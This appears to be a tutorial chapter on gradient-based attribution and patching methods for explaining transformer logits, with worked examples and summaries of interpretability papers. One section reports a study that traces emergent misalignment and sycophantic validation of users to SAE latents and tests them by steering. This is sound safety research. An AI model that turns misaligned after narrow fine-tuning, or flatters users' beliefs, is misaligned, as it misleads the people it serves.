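An example with one normalisation step shows where the negative scores come from. Let the embedding be $e = (3, 0)$, let a single layer add $o = (0, 4)$, and let the logit be the first coordinate of $e + o$ divided by the length of $e + o$. The sum is $(3, 4)$ and its length is 5, so the logit is 0.6. The gradient of the logit with respect to $e + o$ is $(0.128, -0.096)$.

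| | Fall in the logit on removal | Gradient-times-activation score | Score with the length held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| $o$ | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The layer adds nothing in the direction used to compute the logit, but it makes the vector longer, so division by the length shrinks the embedding's contribution. Without the layer the logit would be 1 instead of 0.6, so the layer's score of −0.384 is close to its actual effect of −0.4. The estimate for the embedding is worse because the gradient reflects only the initial slope, where the logit falls slowly. Halving $e$ lowers the logit only from 0.6 to 0.351, because the vector gets shorter too, and removing the other half lowers it by the remaining 0.351.

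Ali and colleagues prove a closely related result for a single LayerNorm step. If $\epsilon$ is the stabilising constant and $\text{Var}$ is the variance of the entries of the input, the scores before and after normalisation satisfy

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $R(v) = v\, \partial f / \partial v$ is the gradient-times-activation score, $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total gets through. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse.

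They also show that attention breaks conservation. An attention head's output at position $j$ is a weighted average $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} x_i$, leaving aside the value matrix, and a softmax over match scores $q_{ij}$ gives the weights. For centred inputs, they prove that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q, x) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $R$ is now summed over a vector's entries, $x'_j$ is the vector that position $j$ uses to compute its match scores, and $\text{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between match scores and input vectors under position $j$'s attention weights. If the weights were constants, the output would have degree 1 and the last term would disappear. But scaling the inputs also makes the weights more uneven. The factor of 2 appears because each match score is a product of two vectors, so doubling both vectors quadruples it.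 In a pre-norm model this extra term cannot change the overall total, which is zero regardless, but it does affect how the scores are spread over the components.

Ali and colleagues compared the output with the sum of the input embeddings' scores in two trained transformers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. The sum did not track the output, and for digits it was almost anticorrelated with it. The paper on *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, the logit attribution method from the previous section, reports a similar measurement on 200 factual prompts, with a "normed absolute mean residual" of 1.01 for gradient times input. If this is the gap between the sum and the logit, relative to the logit, it is about what we would expect from scores that sum to zero.

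Scores can still rank words well when conservation fails and their total is meaningless. Ali and colleagues started from blanked-out IMDB film reviews and restored the words in order of their scores, highest first. The area under the curve of the correct class's probability was 0.920, compared with 0.673 for a random order. Modified gradient rules that restore conservation, covered in a later section, raised the area to 0.939.

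### Direct logit attribution

To get scores that do sum to the logit, we can keep only a component's direct effect, which goes straight through the residual stream to the output, and hold the final normalisation factor fixed. This is direct logit attribution. For a component with output $c$ at the last position, it gives

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{c\, G}{\sigma}\, U_t$$

where $\sigma$ is the number by which the final normalisation divided the stream on this prompt, $G$ applies its learned scale, and $U_t$ is the unembedding column of the target token. This is what the gradient-times-activation score becomes if the backward pass treats $\sigma$ and the outputs of all later layers as constants. The results are the terms of the sum in the first section, with the normalisation put back in, so they add up to the logit apart from any fixed shift. In the one-number model they are 2, 2 and 2.

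*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models sometimes use a word they were told to avoid, applies the formula separately to the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. The resulting contributions add up to the logit of the forbidden word, so attention and MLP contributions can be compared in the same units.

Freezing the normalisation can introduce a large error. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compute a component's exact direct effect by subtracting its output from the final stream, normalising what remains and comparing the logits. Across every attention head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, direct logit attribution differed from the exact direct effect by 49 percent of the average effect's size, with a 95 percent interval of 30 to 66 percent. The difference was zero in a version of the model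 they fine-tuned to divide by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation. However, the exact effects no longer sum to the logit. In the two-dimensional example, the logit is 0.6, the exact effects are 0.6 and −0.4, and the frozen values are 0.6 and 0.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses a cruder version that drops the final normalisation. It replaces the normalisation with its matrix of derivatives, then replaces that matrix with the identity, which leaves the product of the head's output and the unembedding vector. The resulting scores are biased for heads in early layers, according to the paper, which also offers a variant with a trained correction.

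Direct logit attribution is additive only for logits, since the softmax is not linear. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) splits up the probability instead. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after each chosen layer and assigns that layer the change in the target's probability since the previous chosen layer, so the changes add up to the final probability minus the probability at the starting point. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writes "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the token "capital" gains 0.96 of its probability by layer 12, loses 0.08 at layer 14 and regains it at layer 15.

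These numbers also leave out what later layers do with a layer's output. Nguyen presents this as unavoidable, because a method cannot both measure total effects and sum exactly to the change in probability. The one-number model has the same problem with logits, since its total effects of 6, 3 and 2 add up to 11 rather than 6. Even an exact sum is not evidence that the split identifies the layers that matter. Nguyen proposes using ablation to test whether it does.

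### Tracing a logit back to the input words

Direct logit attribution assigns the logit to layers and heads. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues used on the choice between "has" and "have", extends this attribution to the words of the prompt.

An attention layer's output at the last position is a sum of vectors, one for each position it reads from, plus a bias. Multiplying each vector by the unembedding column of the target token gives that position's contribution to the logit. But by the middle of the model, the stream at the position of "upon" also contains information from other words. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates, for each layer, what fraction of every stream vector came from each vector in the layer below. The fractions for each vector sum to one, and multiplying the layers' matrices of fractions together traces every vector back to the input words.

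In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the next word is "time". The streams at the second and third positions contribute 10 and 4 logits. The word "upon" makes up half of the second-position stream and a quarter of the third-position stream, so it receives $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$ logits. The word's final score is the sum of these results over all layers. Because the fractions for each stream sum to one, the scores of all the words add up to the attention layers' part of the logit, apart from biases. Ferrando and colleagues treat the MLPs' part separately and split it by neuron. They found, for example, one neuron that favours singular nouns after "this" and "that".

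Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which a known word determines a grammatical choice, such as a subject that determines the form of a verb. ALTI-Logit ranked this word higher than gradient-based methods or word deletion did. A simpler version that ignores mixing between positions also did well, but tracking the mixing helped when the deciding word was far from the prediction. This is evidence that the scores agree with grammar, but it doesn't quite show what the model used. The fractions also don't depend on the target token, so if "upon" makes up half of a vector, it gets half of that vector's logits, even if they all came from the other half. Ferrando and colleagues recommend the method as a debugging tool alongside others.

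### When direct and total effects disagree

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total and direct effects as interventions. For the total effect, we change a component's output and let all later layers respond. For the direct effect, we make the same change but hold every other component at its original value. Ablation measures the total effect, the gradient-times-activation score estimates it, and direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect.

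A component's total effect can be larger or smaller than its direct effect. A component at an earlier position has no direct effect. Early layers often have large total effects and almost no direct effect, since they mainly supply information for later layers to use.

McGrath and colleagues ran a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. On most prompts and in most layers, this ablation lowered the logit of the top token by less than the layer's direct effect. For later layers, one might have expected a drop at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt the layers above.

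Later layers made up for the loss in two ways. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the top token. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored most of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such backups from dropout.

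Gradients detect compensation that responds to small changes in a component, but they miss backups that only large changes trigger. McGrath and colleagues describe two toy cases in which a component outputs $x$ and a later one adds $f$, giving $x + f$. In both cases, removing $x$ leaves the result unchanged. In the erasure case, $f = -x$, and the gradient-times-activation score is zero because the derivative includes the cancellation. In the self-repair case, $f$ is zero while $x$ has its normal value and replaces $x$ as soon as $x$ changes. But if the backup starts only once $x$ has fallen some way, the derivative at the normal value does not reflect it, and $x$ receives its full direct effect as its score. McGrath and colleagues found that compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect across prompts, but this does not show that compensation grows steadily as one component shrinks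 to zero.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary training text. It defines self-repair as the part of a lost direct effect that does not show up in the logit. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. In Pythia-1B, on a million tokens, many heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the lost direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

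Some of this happened even in the last layer, where no later attention or MLP layer can respond. The cause there is the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers it divides by before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit $z$ changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\, \Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and all the remaining contributions grow. In the two-dimensional example, removing $o$ shortens the vector from 5 to 3 and leaves the direct effect unchanged, so the logit rises by $(5/3 - 1) \times 0.6 = 0.4$, as the table shows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30 percent of self-repair. Direct logit attribution leaves out the rescaling, but the gradient-times-activation score includes a linear estimate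 of it.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The cosine similarity, which would be −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger over time. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

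A layer's direct effect therefore includes material that the next layer removes, and direct logit attribution may show two neighbouring layers with large contributions of opposite sign that mostly cancel. The gradient should capture much of this correction, because the correction responds roughly in proportion to small changes. Patrawala and colleagues used a layer's matrix of derivatives, which the backward pass also multiplies by, to find which directions the next layer cancels and which it reinforces. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. Direct logit attribution on GPT-2, which many of the studies above used, may therefore look more reliable than it would on newer models.

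## Choosing the value an activation is compared with

A gradient-times-activation score estimates how far the target logit would fall if a component's activation went to zero. The Taylor expansion behind it works for any other value too. If $b$ is the value we compare the activation with, called the baseline, then

$$z(h) - z(b) \approx (h - b)\cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial h}$$

and $b = 0$ gives back the original score. Changing the baseline subtracts $b \cdot \partial z/\partial h$ from the score and needs no new backward pass. But it can reverse the ranking of the components, because a component's contribution depends on what we suppose it would have output instead.

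### Zero, average and counterfactual baselines

The table shows four invented neurons on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the logit of "Rome" as the target. The last three columns give each neuron's score when the baseline is zero, its average activation over ordinary text, or its activation on "The Louvre is in".

| Neuron is active on | Gradient | Activation | Average | On the Louvre prompt | Score, zero | Score, average | Score, Louvre |
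|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: almost all text | 0.5 | 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B: statements of location | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| C: landmarks in Rome | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| D: landmarks in Paris | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

A different neuron comes first under each baseline. With a baseline of zero, the score estimates what would happen if the neuron output nothing, so neuron A ranks highest even though it does the same thing on every prompt. With the average, the score reflects only what is unusual about this prompt, and A's score falls almost to zero. With the Louvre prompt, known as a counterfactual baseline, the score reflects only what differs between the two landmarks, and B's score falls to zero as well. Neuron D always scores zero under a zero baseline because it is inactive on the Colosseum prompt, but its inactivity is part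 of why the model prefers "Rome" here and not on the Louvre prompt.

An average also depends on the texts that go into it. When *Sparse Feature Circuits* tests a set of components, it replaces all the others with their averages over prompts of the same task, computed separately at each token position. These averages keep information about the task but not about the specific input. If we averaged neuron B over landmark prompts only, its baseline would be 4 and its score would drop from 3.5 to zero.

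Averaging the scores themselves over many prompts can cause another problem. For a component with a single number $h$ as its activation and a gradient $g$, the average score with a zero baseline is

$$\overline{h\,g} = \bar h\,\bar g + \text{Cov}(h, g)$$

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derive this split for the ablation of SAE latents. If the baseline is the average over the same prompts, the first term is zero and only the covariance remains. A latent with a constant gradient would then have an average score of exactly zero, however strongly it affected each prompt, because its positive scores on some prompts would cancel its negative scores on others. We can avoid this by averaging the absolute values of the scores or taking the baseline from a wider set of texts. Guo and colleagues found that, under a zero baseline, the covariance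 was larger than the other term for a substantial share of the latents they examined.

The choice of baseline also changes the results when researchers measure the effect of each replacement directly, so the disagreement between baselines is not just an error of the linear estimate. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) ranked the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small by how much ablating each one damaged the model's predictions on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". The ranking under counterfactual replacement had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking under zero ablation and 0.825 with the ranking under average ablation.

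Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A value of zero might make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant that harms the predictions least. For the median component, this constant did only 11 percent of the damage done by zero and 33 percent of the damage done by the average. Since any constant deletes all information about the prompt, they attribute the extra damage from zero and the average to spoofing. Their method needs a separate search for every component, so it loses much of the speed of gradient-based scores.

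Counterfactual baselines, which come from a second prompt, have the advantage of being values the component actually takes. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use them for this reason in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models. They add that the second prompt largely defines the task. For example, replacing a name in the Mary-and-John sentence with a random one picks out the components that choose the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

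Because the scores cover only what differs between the prompts, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ slightly to explore what a component does. To confirm that a set of components is complete, they recommend prompts that vary everything the set is supposed to handle.

Many behaviours have no natural second prompt. For example, it is hard to say what the counterfactual version of a long, open-ended reply would be. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the other prompt's value for paired prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and zero for single texts. For some questions the choice matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that removing the heads and MLPs selected for one task harms other tasks about as much, whether removal means setting activations to zero or replacing them with averages.

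### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching, with another prompt's activation as the baseline. Nanda calls the prompt with the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other "corrupted". The procedure below uses the Colosseum prompt as the clean one.

1. Choose a target, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
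3. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and store those activations too.
4. Run a backward pass from the target on the corrupted prompt, and keep the gradient with respect to every activation.
5. For each component, compute

$$(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{corr}}$$

The result estimates how much the target would rise if we pasted the component's clean activation into the corrupted run. Suppose the target is −3 on the corrupted Louvre prompt, and a component outputs −1 on that prompt and 2 on the clean Colosseum prompt. If the gradient on the Louvre prompt is 0.8, the score is $(2 - (-1)) \times 0.8 = 2.4$, so pasting in the clean activation should raise the target to about −0.6.

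Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the method in the other direction. They take the gradient from the clean run and multiply it by the corrupted activation minus the clean one, which estimates the effect of corrupting one component in an otherwise clean run. If the target is 4 and the gradient is 0.5 on the Colosseum prompt, the same component scores $-3 \times 0.5 = -1.5$. Here a negative score means that the component supports the clean answer, whereas in Nanda's version a positive score does. Syed and colleagues' score is the generalised gradient-times-activation score, $(h - b) \cdot \partial z/\partial h$, with the sign reversed.

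Reversing the direction changes more than the sign, because the two runs have different gradients. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the model needs both, we can write the target as $AB$. The gradient with respect to $A$ is then $B$, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, so only the clean-run gradient gives $A$ a nonzero attribution. If either input is enough, the target is $A + B - AB$ and the gradient is $1 - B$, so only the corrupted-run gradient does. Patching itself has the same problem, since noising misses $A$ when either input is enough and denoising misses it when the model needs both.

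It is worth checking which run supplies the gradient in a given piece of software, as this isn't always obvious. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that one benchmark method, which averages gradients between the two runs, takes its gradient at the counterfactual input when set to a single step.

The choice of target also matters. Some researchers measure the effect of patching by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Syed and colleagues point out that this cannot work with a gradient from the clean run. The divergence from the clean output is at its minimum of zero there, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero. They use targets such as the logit difference instead.

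The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and scoring both directions takes one more backward pass. Nanda finds that the estimates are poor for large changes, such as replacing a whole residual stream vector (the next section covers these failures).

The prompts need to correspond position by position, and having the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee this. Nanda compares "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with a version about the Colosseum. Patching the stream had a large effect at two different positions within the landmark's name. He guesses that the model recognises one landmark a token earlier than the other. Patching at one position would then bring in information about the Eiffel Tower, while patching at the other would only destroy information about the Colosseum, though both raise the logit of "Paris" relative to "Rome".

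Nanda also describes a version for attention weights that needs only one prompt. It multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. On the Mary-and-John task, it quickly found many of the important heads. But it may also pick up connections that serve more general purposes, such as establishing that a name should come next, because there is no second prompt to cancel them out.

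### From components to connections

Component scores don't show how components work together. If two heads score highly, the later one may use the earlier one's output, or they may act independently. Researchers represent possible connections as edges in a graph, with an edge from each component to every later component that can take its output as input. The components and edges that carry out a particular task form a circuit.

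To patch a single edge from component $u$ to component $v$, we change $u$'s output only in the copy of the residual stream that $v$ reads. All other components continue to receive the original. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so measuring each one is even more expensive than patching components. Edge attribution patching, the method of Syed and colleagues, estimates the effect as

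$$(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

where $x_v$ is the input to $v$. One backward pass is enough for all edges because $x_v$ is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the stream. A small change along any edge into $v$ has the same effect as an equal change in $x_v$, so all these edges share one gradient. Attention heads have separate inputs for their queries and keys (which determine the attention weights) and their values (which supply the content), and each of these inputs has its own gradient. Nanda had worked out the same extension with the gradient from the corrupted run. He notes that the scores of all edges into a component, including the edge from the embedding, add up to the component's own total.

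Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the absolute value of their average score over many prompt pairs and kept the top ones as the circuit. They compared the result with that of ACDC (automated circuit discovery), an earlier method that goes through the graph and removes an edge if actually patching it has little effect. They tested both methods on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand: choosing the right name in sentences like the Mary-and-John one, completing a year with a larger number, and filling in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

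For each method, they measured how well the ranking separated edges in the known circuit from edges outside it, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on the name and year tasks, but ACDC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence did better on the Python task. On the name task, only six edges outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

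The estimate beat a method based on the effects it is meant to approximate, even though it was inaccurate. On the Python task, the estimated scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects. A method can find most of a circuit with poor estimates as long as the circuit's edges tend to score further from zero than the other edges. Syed and colleagues also warn that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so an edge that counts as an error may actually matter. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better on the Python task than edge attribution patching alone.

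### OpenAI's study of misaligned completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used an average baseline to look for SAE latents that cause bad behaviour. Their first case was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples (here inaccurate health information) starts to misbehave much more widely. In the second, a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

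The SAE typically has two million latents, too many to test one at a time. OpenAI's earlier method selected latents by how much their activation differed between two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. It found relevant latents both among those whose activation rose and among those whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for example, looks at the latents whose activation fell the most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and finds several related to helpful assistant personas. But a large difference in activation may not affect the behaviour, and the method requires a second, closely related model.

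The attribution method needs only one model. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector of a middle layer at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ its average over a large set of prompts, and $d_i$ the dictionary vector of latent $i$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing leave out the SAE's encoder and work with the projection $a_t \cdot d_i$. They ask how much the log-loss $L$ of a completion, which is its negative log-probability, would rise if the projection took its average value. The linear estimate is

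$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big), \qquad g_t = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}$$

The minus sign is there because a high loss means a low probability. A latent therefore scores highly if its projection is above average and raising it further would make the completion more probable, or if its projection is below average and lowering it further would do so. The scores $\delta_{i,t}$ are averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

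Next, they compute the same score for a second completion of the same prompt, one without the bad behaviour, and subtract it from the first. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical for both completions, and only the gradients differ. The result is a single gradient-times-activation score whose target is the log-probability of the bad completion minus that of the good one. This is similar to using the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris", but for whole completions. A latent that raises both log-probabilities equally cancels out, even if its activation is far above its average.

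They used 35 pairs of completions for emergent misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation. In each case they averaged the differences over all pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages. Many of the top latents for misalignment had dictionary vectors close to the unembedding vectors of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

As a separate check, they steered models with each of the 100 latents by adding a multiple of the latent's dictionary vector to the activations while the model wrote. They steered the misaligned model against the latent to see if it behaved better, and a separate, well-behaved model towards the latent to see if it behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the replies in the misalignment case. Many of the latents had effects beyond the typical range for random latents. In both the misalignment and validation cases, more of the latents selected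 by attribution difference could steer the behaviour than of those selected by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

The same latent ranked first by attribution difference in both cases. Of all the tested latents, it also steered most strongly towards the bad behaviour, with a 53 percent increase in misalignment and a 40 percent increase in undesirable validation. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory replies, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Its effect on validation is more surprising than its effect on misalignment, since agreeing too readily with a user doesn't sound provocative. However, they steered only with latents picked by one of the two selection methods, so some of the other two million may have stronger effects.

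Guo and colleagues provide broader evidence for choosing latents this way. On four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, they chose up to ten latents per task by different criteria and ablated them on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. In three of the four models, attribution was also better on average than a more elaborate statistical method that accounts for dependence between latents.

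In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that the elaborate method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Zeroing the latent it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The gradient closely predicted both results.

### Whether a latent could cause a completion or did cause it

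Steering shows that a latent can produce a behaviour, but it gives limited evidence about why the model produced a particular completion. Adding the provocative vector makes a well-behaved model misbehave whether or not the latent was active when the misaligned model wrote any of the 35 bad replies. Steering against a latent gives better evidence because it tests whether the bad behaviour goes away. But it can push the activation far below its normal value, and it measures how often new replies are bad rather than what one existing reply depended on.

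The attribution score is meant to fill this gap by using the activations from the prompt in question. This is why Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using completions that the model itself produced, as they did for both members of every pair.

Even on the model's own completions, a high score for a direction doesn't guarantee that the model used that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a single direction can mislead. Suppose an activation has two entries, $p$ and $q$, and the logit equals $q$. The entry $p$ is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted prompt, but no later layer uses it. The entry $q$ is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the whole activation correctly leaves the logit unchanged.

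Now suppose we patch only the projection onto the direction $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ from the clean run into the corrupted run. This adds 1 to both entries, so $q$ becomes 1 and the logit rises by 1. The gradient estimate along $d$ is also exactly 1, which matches the experiment even though the model doesn't use the difference between the prompts. The patch turns a difference that later layers don't use into a change in an entry that they use. The formula for $\delta_{i,t}$ has the same structure, with the average in place of the other prompt's value. SAE dictionary vectors may be less prone to this than directions chosen for their effect, because the SAE learns them by reconstructing real activations, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

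A more direct test than steering would be to set each latent's projection to its average on the original prompts and measure the change in the log-loss of the existing completions, rather than estimating it linearly. For 100 latents and 35 pairs, this takes about 7,000 forward passes, which is practical for a shortlist but not for two million latents. The test would still intervene along only one direction, so it would share the weakness just described. Guo and colleagues also caution that whether a latent is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism behind a behaviour is a broader question than what one intervention does.

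## When the linear estimate is wrong, and corrections that use curvature or a path

Suppose the logit is $z = 10\,\sigma(h)$, where $h$ is a component's activation and $\sigma(h) = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$ is the sigmoid function. On one prompt $h = 6$ and the logit is 9.98. The curve is almost flat here, with a slope of 0.0247, so the gradient-times-activation score is $6 \times 0.0247 \approx 0.15$. But setting $h$ to zero lowers the logit to 5, a drop of 4.98, so the score misses 97 percent of the effect. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that a small change in $h$ barely affects the logit even though a large decrease still lowers it substantially.

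We can try to repair the estimate with the next term of the Taylor expansion, which uses the curvature:

$$z(h) - z(0) \approx h\,z'(h) - \tfrac12 h^2 z''(h) = 0.15 + 0.44 = 0.59$$

This estimate is four times the linear one but still only 12 percent of the true effect. The logit gains 4.5 of its 4.98 between $h = 0$ and $h = 3$, and the slope and curvature at $h = 6$ predict that gain poorly. Adding a third-order term raises the estimate only to about 1.5.

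It works much better to measure the slope at several points between 0 and 6 and take the average. In the limit of infinitely many points this gives the exact effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus:

$$h \int_0^1 z'(th)\, dt = z(h) - z(0) = 4.98$$

Five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2 and 5.4) already give 4.98. Most corrections to the linear estimate use either curvature or a path like this one. Others recompute the one step that causes the error, or measure some of the errors directly.

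### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues studied in 2024 where attribution patching fails, and later corrections build on their results. They looked for important components that were left off the shortlist because their linear estimates were low, and many of those they found were queries and keys. An attention head takes the dot product of the query at the position it writes to and the key at each position it reads from, and a softmax turns these products into weights. If one key changes and the others stay the same, the weight on that key's position is a sigmoid of its dot product. A head that puts 99.75 percent of its weight on one position is therefore in the same state as the example at $h = 6$, and almost no gradient reaches its query or keys.

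Their fix computes the softmax exactly and keeps the linear estimate for the rest of the model. For queries it works as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt. Store the keys, the attention weights $a$ and the gradient of the target with respect to each weight.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights the head would have after the patch.
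4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the results:

$$(a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

If the logit in the example is 10 times an attention weight, this gives $10 \times (0.5 - 0.9975) = -4.98$, which is exactly right.

Keys are harder because every later position can attend to them. Recomputing the attention weights for each changed key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key multiplies a head's attention weights on all the other positions by a common factor, and using this fact reduces the time to the square of the length. The whole fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

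### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues also found neurons that scored near zero because their direct and indirect effects had opposite signs. Suppose a neuron raises the logit by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 11 percent, that effect becomes about −5 and the neuron scores about zero, even though the estimate of each effect is fairly accurate.

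The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It averages the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and multiplies by $L/(L-1)$, because dropping the neuron's own layer always gives zero. Take a four-layer model with the neuron in layer 1 and the indirect effect running through layer 3. The four estimates are 0, 0, 5 and 0, so the result is $5/3 \approx 1.7$. This is a poor estimate of the true effect of 0.5, but it makes the neuron more likely to reach the shortlist, where patching will give the correct value. GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results.

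Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and the two fixes improved it further. In the 12-billion-parameter model, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, the attention fix removed most of the serious misses among attention components. GradDrop helped the worst-ranked neurons most. Two of the three neurons they highlight had direct effects of 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, which fits the cancellation account. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

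Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend both fixes for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention fix for attention components and neither fix for neurons. They evaluated rankings and how much compute the search took, but did not report how close the corrected scores came to the measured effects.

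The shortlist may still miss some important components. To limit this risk, the researchers patch random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's effect. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect missed, at a chosen confidence level. This takes many samples on a single pair of prompts, but over a large set of prompts it can take much less compute than patching 1,024 shortlisted components on every pair.

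### Averaging the gradient along a path

The averaging in the opening example is called integrated gradients. *EAP-GP* (2025) credits it to a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, who used it to score input features. For an internal activation with baseline $b$, the score is

$$(h - b) \cdot \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right|_{b + t(h-b)} dt$$

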